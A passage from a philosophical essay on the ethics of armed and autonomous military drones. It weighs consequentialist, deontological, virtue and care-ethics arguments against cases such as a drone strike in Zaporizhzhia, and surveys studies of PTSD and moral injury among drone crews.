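Enemark proposes such a rule in *Enhanced Ethics for Military Users of Armed Drones*. His Combined Arms principle permits armed drones only in combination with troops, crewed ships or crewed aircraft, so that a government cannot fight without risking any of its own people. In a particular operation this could get soldiers killed for no tactical benefit, which Strawser's principle forbids. Enemark supports the rule because he expects it would make governments resort to violence less often. The disagreement is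 partly about how many unjustified strikes the rule would prevent and how many soldiers would die because of it, and nobody has good figures for either.

Act consequentialists object that it is irrational to follow a rule when breaking it would clearly save lives. But commanders seldom know *e*, *c* or *d* for a particular attack, and they have reasons to be optimistic about their own weapons. It is also easier for an inspector to check whether an army follows a rule than whether hundreds of officers each estimated the harm honestly. Exceptions are sensible where the figures are plainly different, as with a ship's defences against incoming missiles, where waiting for approval could kill everyone aboard. It is better to write these exceptions into the rule beforehand than to leave them to an officer under fire.

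### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

A working link between the pilot and the drone in Zaporizhzhia could have saved Tetiana Bubynets only if the pilot had wanted to spare civilians. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing these drones against civilian objects such as petrol pumps and propane tanks, as well as military recruitment centres. A skilled pilot with the same orders might have steered round the wall and blown up the tanks, possibly killing more people.

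In the formula, *c* measures how often an operator stops wrongful strikes, and it is zero for an operator who shares the attack's aim. Human control over the last seconds would therefore have had little expected value here unless the pilot's aims differed from the planners'. The best chance to prevent the deaths came earlier, when somebody decided to test an experimental weapon on a petrol station in a city rather than on an empty range.

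Forward-looking responsibility falls mainly on the people who chose the targets and authorised the tests, since a credible threat of punishment might change what they do next. Nvidia says it doesn't sell the modules in Russia and cannot track each one after resale. A consequentialist would set aside Nvidia's possible guilt and ask whether stricter checks on resellers would keep enough modules out of weapons to justify the trouble for students and small companies. The benefit may be modest, given what has already got past the export restrictions.

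### When the totals favour removing people

The main moral objection to this approach is that it would permit removing people from decisions to kill whenever that saved more lives overall. Suppose that switching to autonomous drones would save 30 soldiers but kill 20 more villagers. If every life counts equally, the switch is an improvement, and the calculation already includes any complaint the villagers could make. Yet they gain nothing and die so that other people can be safer. Simpson and Müller defend autonomous weapons but avoid this result. They note that most defenders have argued from consequences, and they instead base their case on whether the weapons redistribute risk fairly.

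A consequentialist can reply that the example leaves out resentment, retaliation and the temptation to fight more often, which might reverse the total. This may well be true, but it does not answer the objection, because a critic can always change the example so that those effects are too small to reverse it. Some consequentialists instead give extra weight to harm that falls on people who gain nothing. With enough weight, the 20 villagers count for more than the 30 soldiers, but this reply depends on a judgement about fairness that does not come from the totals.

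The more direct reply is to accept the implication and point to the harm the alternative would cause. In the last row of the table, requiring approval leads to 20 more deaths. If those 20 people are civilians, anyone who still insists on approval must explain to their families why a procedure mattered more than their lives. Arkin similarly compares autonomous weapons with precision-guided munitions, whose use in cities Human Rights Watch has described as a moral imperative. If a more accurate weapon is obligatory because it spares civilians, he sees no reason to treat a more accurate machine differently.

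Even some opponents of autonomous weapons grant this reply some force. Sparrow, who had argued that these weapons leave nobody responsible, concedes in *Robots and Respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted domains is stronger than critics have typically acknowledged. He still thinks that it may fail to respect the humanity of the people it kills, a wrong that would remain however many lives were saved.

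## Duties and dignity: whether a machine may decide to kill

Deontologists are concerned with wrongs that remain however many lives a weapon saves. To identify objections of this kind, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, imagine a just war in which autonomous weapons would bring victory with the fewest deaths among civilians, enemy soldiers and one's own troops. An objection is deontological if it still counts against using the weapons in that war. Complaints about poor cameras or crude software do not qualify, because better engineering would answer them.

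People owe many of their duties to a particular person. A surgeon, for example, owes it to the patient to ask for consent, and a patient who wasn't asked has a complaint even if the operation goes well. On the deontological view, anyone about to kill also owes the person who may die at least a judgement about whether there is good enough reason to kill them. People can often delegate a duty, as when the surgeon sends a colleague to explain the risks, but only to a moral agent, someone who understands moral reasons and can act on them. If a drone is not a moral agent, the duty to judge stays with people, and an attack made without a person's judgement wrongs its victim. Human control would then matter even if the software never made a mistake.

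### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), which he wrote for the UN Human Rights Council, he held that robots should not have the power of life and death over people. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013), a coalition that wants a ban, quotes him as calling this an "overriding consideration". If it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide to kill, no level of technical competence can make it right, even against enemy fighters. UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* reports his view that taking any human life deserves, at a minimum, "some deliberation".

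*On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) argues that individuals, armies and states have a legal as well as a moral duty not to give a machine the authority or the capability to start using lethal force independently. Asaro derives this duty partly from human rights, as the paper's subtitle, *Human rights, automation, and the dehumanization of lethal decision-making*, suggests. Skerker and colleagues cite his example of due process, which includes a chance to question a rule and to appeal to another person's understanding, neither of which is possible when a machine applies the rule.

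Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every person has dignity, a worth that others must take into account before they may kill that person.
2. Taking it into account requires somebody to weigh the person's life against the reasons for ending it.
3. Only a being that understands the value of a human life can do this.
4. Software has no such understanding.
5. Therefore, to kill someone on the decision of software alone violates that person's dignity.

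Human Rights Watch defends the fourth premise by arguing that machines are not living beings, and adds that their algorithms reduce people to data points. The premise holds for the object-recognition software in a cheap drone, though philosophers can dispute what some future machine might understand.

The second premise is harder to defend. It suits policing, where officers may normally shoot only because of what a particular person is doing. Heyns called the use of unmanned systems to apply force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity", according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018). But in war, soldiers may attack enemy soldiers because of their role, without asking whether a particular sentry or driver deserves to die. If dignity requires somebody to weigh each life separately, most modern warfare violates it.

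The word "dignity" is also ambiguous. It can mean a status that every human being always has, or a condition that ill-treatment can destroy. No weapon can remove dignity in the first sense, although its user can fail to respect it. In the second sense, a slow death from burns seems a greater offence against dignity than a quick one from an autonomous drone. Amanda Sharkey (2018), who works on robot ethics, examined several such meanings and found that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in more than one of them. But so can other weapons and technologies, so she advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* argues instead that campaigners should put dignity first. Sharkey's advice seems sounder, because an argument that also condemns many accepted weapons cannot by itself justify singling out autonomous ones.

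### Acting for the right reasons

Imagine a soldier who enlists because he wants to kill people of a race he hates. He fights in a just war and shoots only lawful targets, so a record of his actions would look the same as a good soldier's. Most people would still object to sending him. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, the last of whom defends remotely piloted drones, use racist and sociopathic soldiers to support the view that motives matter in war. They then argue against autonomous weapons:

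1. Whoever decides to kill in war must act for the reasons that justify the killing, for example that the target is an enemy fighter who threatens others.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires, or at least an attitude towards something *as* a reason.
3. An autonomous weapon has no such mental states.
4. When it selects a target, the weapon decides whom to kill.
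5. Therefore, there is a serious moral objection to using it, even if it always selects the targets that a good soldier would have chosen.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that other considerations could outweigh this objection, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

Skerker and colleagues, who include Purves and Jenkins, later pointed out that this argument is weakened because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from hatred, a concern about bad motives would favour replacing them with machines. In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024), James Simpson goes further and rejects the argument as unsound.

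The example of the racist soldier also supports the argument less than it seems to. Presumably his hatred disturbs people, and a drone has none. The argument needs a different claim, that killing for *no* reason is wrong even when a good reason exists. This is somewhat plausible, since few people would accept a judge who reached correct verdicts by rolling dice. But a person launches the drone and may well have reasons, so the fourth premise needs more defence than the other three.

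### Respect between combatants

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins look to the relationship between enemies for what might be wrong with letting a machine decide to kill. They start from the *moral equality of combatants*, the traditional doctrine that soldiers on both sides may kill each other without wronging anyone if they follow the rules of war. The doctrine needs an explanation because killing someone is normally a grave wrong.

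Their explanation relies on two kinds of right. A *claim-right* is a right that others must not treat someone in a certain way, and a *liberty-right* is a permission. By giving up a claim-right, one person creates a liberty-right for another. Residents of a just state, for example, cede some of their claim-rights to the police, so that an officer who follows due process can arrest a suspect without wronging them. Similarly, soldiers cede their claim-right against direct attack to enemy soldiers who follow the rules and serve a basically just state. In return, they receive permission to attack those enemies. Nobody signs such an agreement, but volunteers accept its terms when they take on the role. The argument continues:

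1. To target enemy soldiers without wronging them, an attacker must hold the permission that they have ceded.
2. People can cede such a permission only to someone capable of bearing duties, which requires an appreciation of the value of human life and of moral rules as moral.
3. A machine cannot bear duties, because it has no life of its own to value and so cannot grasp what another's life means to them.
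4. An officer who holds the permission may not pass the task of killing to something that cannot hold it.
5. Therefore, an officer who lets an autonomous weapon target soldiers wrongs them.

Skerker and colleagues compare the officer to an accountant who may read a client's papers but may not send them to another firm, and to an executive who may not leave negotiations to his seven-year-old daughter. An army of trained dogs would wrong its enemies in the same way. On this view, it could matter who selects the target even if a soldier would have been allowed to kill the same people.

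This argument, however, assumes that soldiers may kill even when they fight for an unjust cause, which many philosophers deny. Skerker and colleagues say they want to state a common aversion precisely, not to convince sceptics, and one of the three admits that he does not find death by robot worse than death by terrorist.

They also answer a dilemma. If a weapon is too simple to follow the laws of war, it is a tool, and the person who uses it does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, it may be a moral agent, in which case soldiers could cede rights to it. They reject the second half. A machine incapable of moral judgement might still break the rules less often than people because it makes fewer *empirical* mistakes, such as taking a camera for a gun, and fewer *practical* ones, such as reacting a moment too late. But they accept the first half, which greatly narrows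 their argument. It then applies to highly sophisticated weapons of the future, but not to the crude drones that armies are testing now.

### Landmines, artillery and indifferent soldiers

The arguments lead to different conclusions about four hard cases. The table assumes that all the people killed are enemy soldiers.

| Case | Dignity | Right reasons | Respect between combatants |
|---|---|---|---|
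| Anti-personnel landmine | Wrong, since nobody weighs the life of whoever steps on it | Acceptable if the person who laid it had good reasons | Acceptable, since the mine is only a tool |
| Artillery fired at unseen soldiers | Wrong if someone must weigh each life, acceptable if weighing the group is enough | Acceptable if those who order the attack have good reasons | Acceptable |
| Autonomous drone that attacks only vehicles | Wrong if anyone is inside | Wrong if anyone is inside | Wrong only if someone is inside and the drone is sophisticated |
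| Soldier who kills with indifference | Wrong if the soldier must actually weigh the life | Wrong | Acceptable if the soldier is capable of moral concern |

Landmines are a problem for anyone who thinks the wrong of letting machines kill began with artificial intelligence. Many people condemn mines because they kill civilians, but whether they do depends on how armies use them. Sparrow's *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), a rejoinder to Jenkins and Purves, gives the example of mines that protect a fixed installation, in a marked area fenced to keep civilians out. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept the odd result that a mine able to tell soldiers from children would face an objection that an ordinary mine does not, because only the improved mine would choose whom to kill. They add that sparing the children could outweigh this objection. Even so, it is hard to believe that the improvement wrongs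 the soldiers in a new way.

An artillery crew might shell a wood because scouts have reported a company of enemy soldiers there. Nobody knows who the soldiers are, yet few people would call this an affront to their dignity. Heyns's "some deliberation" can presumably be about the group. But a commander who sends an autonomous drone into the same wood on the same report has deliberated just as much. The two attacks differ in this respect only if the drone can go on to places nobody has reported on. On this reading, dignity requires a human judgement that is specific and recent enough to cover the people who die. Article 36 reaches a similar position on legal grounds when it warns against stretching one "attack" over a whole region.

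Keeping human bodies out of a drone's target profile is not enough. A drone that attacks only vehicles can still kill a truck driver without its software detecting that there is a driver. If the wrong lies in failing to weigh a life, the driver has at least as strong a complaint as a soldier attacked on foot.

The *indifferent soldier* raises the opposite difficulty, since a person decides to kill but gives the victim no moral consideration. Skerker and colleagues base their view on the soldier's capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not the soldier uses it. On this view the soldier may still fight, but it is unclear what victims gain from a capacity that their killer never used. One possible answer is that they, or their families, can at least demand reasons from the soldier. Indifference may also spread with the technology. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous violence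 dehumanises the people who carry it out as well as its targets, and that authorisation and routine make this worse.

### The bomb and the commander's reasons

Scharre finds the appeal to dignity "almost bizarre", since no tradition gives combatants a right to a dignified death. A bomb may cause more suffering than an autonomous weapon, and its victim receives no personal consideration either. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* replies that the objection isn't about the manner of death. In Kant's moral philosophy, moral agents owe each other respect, so two identical deaths can differ morally. Similarly, a tenant evicted because a judge tossed a coin has been wronged, even if a fair hearing would also have ended in her eviction.

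This answers the claim that identical outcomes must be morally identical, but it does not distinguish drones from bombs, because bombing victims get no hearing either. Jenkins and Purves made that point against Sparrow in a response also called *Robots and Respect*, which argues that the supposed difference between autonomous and accepted weapons is illusory.

People generally agree that the person who orders a bombing does the killing. Perhaps the same is true of a commander who deploys an autonomous drone, in which case the commander's reasons are the ones that count. The philosopher Susanne Burri takes roughly this view in a passage quoted in *A case for “killer robots”*. She argues that machines do not have to be sophisticated moral thinkers if a conscientious commander uses them only where they can recognise sufficient conditions for permissible killing. MacIntosh (2017) reaches a similar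 conclusion by comparing the robot to a soldier, since both carry out a task that someone else has delegated to them and does not directly control.

MacIntosh's comparison with soldiers is risky for his own side. Soldiers can take over a task because they can take over its duties, and Skerker and colleagues deny that machines can do this. It is safer to compare the drone to a shell, which is a tool. Skerker and colleagues give the example of an accountant who may not send a client's papers to another firm, but an accountant who enters the figures in a spreadsheet has not passed them to anyone. Sparrow admits in *Robots and Respect* that his argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a means by which commanders kill, whether using it shows disrespect depends largely on convention, as it does with an insulting gesture. Conventions can matter a great deal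 to the people who share them, but they change, and armies could come to regard autonomous drones as they now regard artillery.

For today's drones, the commander's side has the stronger case. However, a commander's reasons for an attack depend on what the commander knows. An officer who knows that a column of enemy trucks is on a certain road has a reason to attack those trucks. An officer who sends a drone to search a district all afternoon has, at most, a reason to attack any enemy trucks it finds, and has not judged whether to attack a particular truck that happens to be carrying prisoners. The case therefore holds for well-informed commanders but weakens as the drone's freedom grows.

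### Whether software can carry out a duty

Engineers might write the duties of a good soldier into the drone. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a separate argument against this. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a blog post by the legal scholar John Danaher, sets it out in three steps:

1. A weapon could exercise moral judgement only if people could codify moral judgement, that is, reduce it to a complete list of principles.
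2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. Therefore, a weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

The philosopher John McDowell's view of rules supports the second premise. He held that, however subtle a code of rules was, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. For example, a rule might forbid firing at anyone with raised hands, but a soldier with two broken arms cannot surrender that way. Adding an exception for the wounded helps only until another unforeseen case arises.

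Danaher disputes the first premise, arguing that programmers don't have to write down moral principles because they can train a machine on many examples and let it work out its own. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, still held that autonomous weapons cannot be full ethical agents because their coding restricts them. But large language models now discuss moral problems fluently without anyone having listed the principles they apply, so the first premise no longer looks credible. Training creates a separate reliability problem, as shown by the classifier that learned to detect snow instead of wolves.

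A reliable machine might still not be doing its duty. Skerker and colleagues describe a boy who refrains from hitting his brother only because he fears punishment. He obeys the rule but does not yet understand why it is a moral one. In their view, a machine falls further short of duty than the boy, since it treats a rule against shooting prisoners as the same kind of rule as one for matching shirts and ties.

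Some duties require only that something does not happen, such as a bomb falling on a hospital. A commander can fulfil part of such a duty through software, just as a hunter can through a safety catch. The precaution is still the commander's, and the commander remains responsible for checking that it works. Other duties require someone to consider a question, such as whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive. Software can supply estimates for that judgement, but the duty is not fulfilled unless a person makes it, even if the software's answer is correct.

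### Conflicting duties and orders

Suppose enemy infantry are about to overrun a field hospital. Jamming has cut every radio link, and the only weapon that could stop the attack in time is a drone that chooses which soldiers to attack without human input. The commander has a duty to protect the patients and, on the dignity view, a duty not to let software choose whom to kill. An absolutist would refuse to launch the drone. Moderate deontologists follow W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who held that one duty can outweigh another and that no formula determines which matters more in a given case. They usually require much more than a small saving in lives before setting aside a duty owed to someone.

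Philosophical Disquisitions gives an invented example in which a soldier with sound moral judgement picks inappropriate targets 20% of the time because he is slow and misses things. A machine with no moral judgement does so only 5% of the time. Choosing the soldier would mean three more wrongful attacks in every twenty, and it is difficult to see this as respect for the people they hit. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a deontological case for a total ban, which faces the similar objection that it asks too much if autonomous weapons could cut casualties by even 10%. The summary's reply is that most unlawful deaths result from military strategy, not rogue soldiers, so a better strategy could save those lives without the machines. This is a good reason to look for alternatives first, but it does not help the commander at the hospital.

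Some defensive weapons do not create this conflict. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles does not target a person, so the duty to weigh a life arises only if someone is in the line of fire.

Orders can deprive human control of its moral value. An operator instructed to approve every target on a list exercises no judgement. A sentry who must shoot anyone crossing a line acts much like a mine, except that the sentry can see that the intruder is a child and disobey. The law also relies on this ability, since obedience is generally no excuse for a manifestly unlawful attack. For approval to give potential victims what deontologists think people owe them, the person approving must therefore be free to refuse and know enough to have a reason to. On the peacekeeping patrol, a soldier under orders to engage anyone armed may rely on the label "rifle" on the screen alone, unless the display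 is designed to remind the soldier of their own duties. The officers who gave such orders share the blame for what follows.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Two people whom Kramer interviewed described the Russian drone differently. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands air defences in Zaporizhzhia, said that machines were making decisions to strike. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality". Kushnikov's description fits the investigators' account better, since nothing in that account suggests that the software selected a person.

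The strike therefore did not directly violate the principle that a machine may not decide to kill a person. The argument about respect between combatants does not count against it either, because the drone was crude and the dead were civilians. Skerker and colleagues hold that civilians give up only their claim against unintended harm from soldiers who scrupulously observe proportionality. If the station served only civilians, they had not given up their claim against this attack, regardless of what guided the drone.

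The more serious wrong came earlier, in the choice of a petrol station as the target. Russia regularly attacked petrol stations. RFE/RL's *Russia Targets Ukrainian Gas Stations With Drone Strikes* (2026) reported that it had destroyed more than 150 of them in three months with another type of drone, the Geran-2. Whoever chose this one had a duty to the people nearby to judge whether anything justified putting their lives at risk. Nobody outside Russia knows whether that person did so, and Kramer reports that the reason for choosing these test targets is unclear. Without a good reason, sending a piloted drone or one with preset coordinates would have been equally wrong.

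Autonomy may have added a smaller wrong. Tetiana Bubynets was running for her life when the drone came down. A pilot watching through the camera would have had a duty to respond to her, whether or not he did. The planners sent a drone with no link to a pilot, and so gave up a chance to keep watch, which gunners never have.

### What the duties rule out

Deontological arguments most strongly support a ban on autonomous weapons that select people as targets, a rule the ICRC also proposes. They apply to the test near Bakhmut, which one academic called a theft of human dignity, according to Tom's Hardware. The same article reports that Ukrainian officials have discussed with defence companies whether to loosen the country's ban on fully autonomous targeting of humans in the final stage of an attack.

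Such a ban would be hard to justify on these grounds if it covered soldiers on foot but not soldiers in trucks. A consistent ban would cover any target likely to contain people, unless a person had judged that particular target or group shortly before the attack. It would also allow exceptions, since neither the right-reasons argument nor Ross's view of duties makes the prohibition absolute.

The case for requiring human approval of each attack is more limited. A person must judge the attack but, as with artillery, need not approve each strike or consider each victim. That judgement can come before launch if it is specific enough. When an attack puts no people at risk, such as one on an empty radar station in a desert, the duties discussed here do not require approval. Those who regard every drone as merely the commander's tool could reject both limits and ask only that commanders judge well.

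## Character, skill and care among those who operate drones

Asking commanders to judge well assumes that armies can produce people who do. This is the main concern of virtue ethicists, who ask what kind of soldier, commander and institution a way of fighting produces. They define virtues as settled traits, such as honesty, courage and compassion, that reliably lead a person to act well.

They also treat taking responsibility as one of these traits, acquired through practice. A responsible officer asks how a drone performed in tests, reports mistakes that nobody else has noticed and doesn't use the software as an excuse. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think less of him if he felt no worse than a bystander. Similarly, an officer may be blameless when a properly tested drone kills a farmer, but a decent one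 would want to face the family and find out what went wrong. This gives the family someone to talk to, but it doesn't close the responsibility gap, since it makes nobody guilty.

### Practical wisdom and restraint

Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, takes her account of virtue mainly from Aristotle. People become honest by telling the truth repeatedly, at first by following the example of someone already honest. In time they learn whom to tell, when and how. Aristotle called this ability to see what a particular situation requires *practical wisdom*, and all the other virtues depend on it.

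He also held that each virtue is a mean between an excess and a deficiency, as courage is between rashness and cowardice. For a drone operator watching men beside a truck, too little restraint would mean firing as soon as the software labels them as fighters, and too much would mean holding back even when they start shooting at a village, because some doubt remains about who they are. The mean depends on the situation rather than lying halfway between these extremes, so it can require firing at once or giving up an attack after hours of preparation.

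A person can act with restraint without having a restrained character. For Aristotle, people act virtuously only if they know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a firm character. An operator who spares a family only because the camera failed meets none of these conditions. Vallor therefore separates moral skill, the practical knowledge of how to act well, from virtue, which also requires using that knowledge reliably and for the right reasons. Moral skill is thus necessary for virtue but not sufficient.

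In her view, military virtue also works as a kind of contract between soldiers and society. It restrains soldiers from harming civilians, lets enemies see each other as professionals and allows veterans to come home as members of the community. She contrasts the parades for American veterans of the Second World War with the indifference or hostility that met those who returned from Vietnam. Her point about restraint doesn't depend on this comparison, which is weak evidence about virtue because many Americans opposed the Vietnam War regardless of how its soldiers behaved.

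### How automation could erode moral skill

Vallor's argument about automation borrows the idea of *deskilling* from the sociology of work, where the standard example is the machinist whose craft lost its value once factories bought automatic tools. Applied to war, it runs as follows:

1. Judging when and how to use force is a skill that people acquire only through repeated practice, with feedback from their results and from more experienced colleagues.
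2. When machines make these judgements, soldiers lose the practice.
3. Supervising a machine's judgements well requires the same skill as making them.
4. Therefore, the more judgements an army delegates, the less able its people become to supervise the machines.

If this is right, keeping a person on the loop would become a less effective safeguard over time, because the first supervisors of autonomous drones would be officers who had learned to judge attacks themselves, but their successors would have learned only to supervise.

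One objection to the first premise is that soldiers in combat rarely have time for moral reflection, so they have little skill to lose. Vallor replies that expertise lets people see the right course quickly, without working it out from principles. A more serious objection is that practice forms bad habits as easily as good ones. The soldiers in Arkin's survey who had hit or kicked civilians were practising too. Feedback in war is also poor, since a unit may never learn whom it shelled. The premise holds for good practice under good officers, so automation removes valuable training in judgement only where soldiers had such practice.

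Whether delegation deprives soldiers of practice in judging attacks depends on what an army delegates. With terminal guidance, pilots still choose the targets, and may choose more of them in a day than before. Vallor accepts that deskilling is an empirical question, and that computers have freed many office workers from copying and filing for more demanding work. Her evidence consists of analogies and of trends towards weapons that give operators a fraction of a second to veto an attack, or that may require them to watch dozens or hundreds of drones at once. Operators learn little about judging attacks under those conditions, but she has no measurements of soldiers' judgement before and after automation. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, still treats deskilling as a forecast, predicting that soldiers will slacken off and that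 military ethics will decay over a longer period.

The third premise is too broad. A judge can review a police shooting without ever having fired a gun, because the judge has months, witnesses and a written law. The supervisor of an autonomous drone has only seconds to notice what is wrong in an image, which is much closer to doing the job than to reviewing it. So the argument applies to people who must veto attacks as they happen, and applies less to slower review before launch or after the strike.

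### Simulators, lessons and debriefing

Vallor doubts that armies can replace the lost practice with training. Reading about the law of war doesn't make anyone good at applying it, and she finds it "highly questionable" that simulations have the richness and moral gravity of real situations.

She underrates simulators. Much of an operator's moral skill is noticing things, such as a raised hand or a child behind a wall, and a simulator can present a hundred surrenders in a week and correct the operator after each. Real combat offers few surrenders, and a beginner's mistake there can kill someone. But operators in a simulator know that the people on the screen aren't real, so it may train perception better than it trains the willingness to call off an attack when superiors are impatient.

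Training can partly prepare people for that pressure. The University of Portsmouth reports that Peter Lee, who studied the experiences of British Reaper crews, taught the ethics of remote warfare to 80% of them, and that Royal Air Force drone pilots must now take training he designed. The university says the changes to training inform pilots' decisions, but it describes no test of whether those decisions improve. Woolley (2025), a British wing commander, asks in the thesis *Remotely Piloted Air Systems and Moral Injury* whether the forces do enough to prepare operators to kill and to live with having killed.

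Debriefing, in which a crew reviews the recording of an attack with an experienced officer, comes closest to the practice Vallor has in mind, because the attack was real. If a drone flies without a link and destroys itself, there is no recording to review, and the crew can discuss only the launch.

Vallor proposes automating only where human judgement is gravely inadequate and leaving soldiers enough real decisions elsewhere. She would also use software for *upskilling*, such as pointing out morally important features of a scene or showing soldiers how their habits compare with the standards of their profession. Some designers of drone displays have taken up this idea. In a later article, *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2014) adds that market and cultural forces do not currently favour upskilling. An army that buys autonomous drones to save money on trained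 pilots is unlikely to spend the savings on developing pilots' judgement.

### Courage and risk in remote war

Courage has traditionally been a soldier's first virtue, but a crew operating a Reaper drone from another continent has little need for physical courage. Some philosophers think this undermines the justification for killing as well as the crew's reputation. On a view that Rebera and Wood (2025) describe as contentious but widely held, combatants may harm each other because each puts the other at risk, so the moral balance is lost when one side can kill in safety. Some scholars conclude that the ethics of war should then rely less on virtues and more on rules.

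The premise is too broad, since gunners and submarine crews have long killed people who couldn't hit back, and few would say each of them needed to be in danger to be justified. It also applies to only some drone crews. Pilots in Ukraine work near the front, where the enemy hunts them. Distance removes one occasion for courage, and rules can't replace the other virtues, because somebody still has to apply the rules.

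Remote crews need moral courage, the readiness to do right at the risk of their careers or their colleagues' respect. Enemark notes that operators may feel pressure to go ahead with a killing when colleagues and commanders are watching the same video. He proposes a principle of *operator discretion*, under which operators may refuse to take part in an authorised strike if they reasonably believe it would be wrong. Commanders will object that a refusal at the wrong moment could cost lives on their own side. Another operator could sometimes take over, but then the strike would still go ahead. The principle is more useful for training, because operators can practise refusing if they have a recognised way to do it, but mostly learn to keep quiet if they would be punished.

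An autonomous drone removes that occasion too. Once it has gone, nobody is left in a position to refuse.

### Distress among drone crews

Psychologists who study how killing at a distance affects drone operators distinguish two conditions. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) involves symptoms such as intrusive memories, avoidance and constant alertness, typically after a threat to life. *Moral injury* is lasting harm from a violation of one's moral beliefs. *Moral Injury in Elite Sport* traces the term to the psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who treated Vietnam veterans whose guilt, shame and anger did not fit PTSD. Shay used it to mean a betrayal of what is right by someone with legitimate authority. In 2009 Brett Litz and colleagues broadened the term to include harm from committing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about acts that violate deeply held beliefs.

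Most of the figures concern PTSD. For *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014) surveyed American Predator and Reaper crews anonymously online. The 1,084 people who completed the survey, 49% of those in the units, rated how much each of 17 symptoms had bothered them in the past month. Forty-seven of them, or 4.3%, reported a pattern of symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. That is below the 10–18% found among troops returning from deployment but well above the under 1% in drone operators' medical records. Operators may hide symptoms from doctors because a diagnosis can ground a pilot. Those who worked more than 50 hours a week or had spent over two years at their station were more likely to meet the criteria, although these factors explained little of the variation.

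*Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) covers 715 American crew members who had been exposed in real time to at least one traumatic event. Of these, 6.15% met the symptom criteria for PTSD on a newer checklist. The risk rose with the number of times they had seen enemy forces kill bystanders, or had felt they shared responsibility for bystanders' deaths or injuries. This held whether or not anyone had anticipated the danger. The survey can't show which caused which, since people who are already distressed may remember more such events or blame themselves more readily.

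*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review by doctors at Chinese military hospitals (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), cites another study in which 8.2% of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within 24 months. It also reports preliminary evidence that crews who carry out strikes suffer more guilt and burnout than crews who only watch, though the two groups' rates of diagnosed PTSD may not differ significantly.

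These studies covered crews who mostly worked far from the fighting. Veteran Hub's *UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life* (2026) draws on interviews with 39 Ukrainian veterans between March and May 2026. Of these, 27 had fought before they worked with drones, and seven had never flown a strike mission. One said that flying did not feel like a computer game and that it was as if "you no longer had legs, but wings". These interviews can't show how common distress is among operators, and because most of the veterans had already fought, it would be hard to tell which distress came from drone work. Better figures on moral injury may come from the United States, where the final draft of the annual defence bill required the Pentagon to study it among drone operators and analysts, according to DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts*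 (2025).

Together, the results count against the idea that distance makes killing feel like a game, at least for most crews. Distance keeps operators physically safe, which probably explains why they have lower rates of PTSD than troops on the ground, but it doesn't shield them from what they see or from feeling responsible for it. A Reaper crew may watch a man for days before killing him and then see the result, which an artillery crew almost never does. In a chapter of *Moralities of Drone Violence* on what he calls "tele-intimate violence", Enemark says he thinks close observation can make a target's humanity apparent and so weaken an operator's willingness to kill. If he is right, watching people closely hurts operators but also gives those people some protection.

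Autonomous drones could spare operators moral injury. *A Taste of Armageddon*, an article that treats moral injury as a deterioration of character, asks whether armed forces are therefore obliged to replace soldiers with machines. An army does owe its operators protection from harm, and it may not let them suffer as a way of protecting civilians. But on Litz's definition, learning about a wrong afterwards can be enough to cause moral injury, so the crew that launches an autonomous drone is safe only as long as it doesn't find out what the drone did. Operators who feel fine because they never asked have avoided the symptoms by giving up the trait that virtue ethicists most want them to have. Shorter shifts, good debriefings and a right to refuse would reduce the harm without weakening that trait.

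### Care for the people below

Care ethicists see people as dependent on one another, as children are on parents and patients on nurses, rather than mainly as independent holders of rights. They think moral duties grow out of this dependence. The psychologist Carol Gilligan drew attention to this way of thinking in 1982. The political theorist Joan Tronto later divided good care into attentiveness to a need, taking responsibility for it, competence in meeting it and responsiveness to how the person being helped reacts.

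Civilians depend heavily on the soldiers who fly drones over them, though the two groups may never meet. Suppose the peacekeeping patrol flies its unarmed drone over the same village every morning. A farmer there can't work safely unless the people watching know that he carries a shovel to his field each day. Attentiveness would mean learning this, and competence would mean telling whoever is on duty. Responsiveness would mean asking the villagers what the flights are like for them, which a camera can't show. A soldier who knows the farmer's routine is also less likely to believe a label that identifies the shovel as a rifle.

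Care ethicists also notice harms that other approaches often omit. The proportionality rule mentions deaths, injuries and damage to objects, but lawyers disagree about whether lasting fear counts. Xue and colleagues report that psychologists have studied drone operators far more than the people who live under drones. The few accounts from those communities describe chronic helplessness and a pervasive fear of the sky. Children are at greater risk of PTSD when their parents have symptoms, so the harm spreads through the relationships that care ethicists emphasise. A drone that never fires can contribute to this harm, because people on the ground can't tell whether it is armed.

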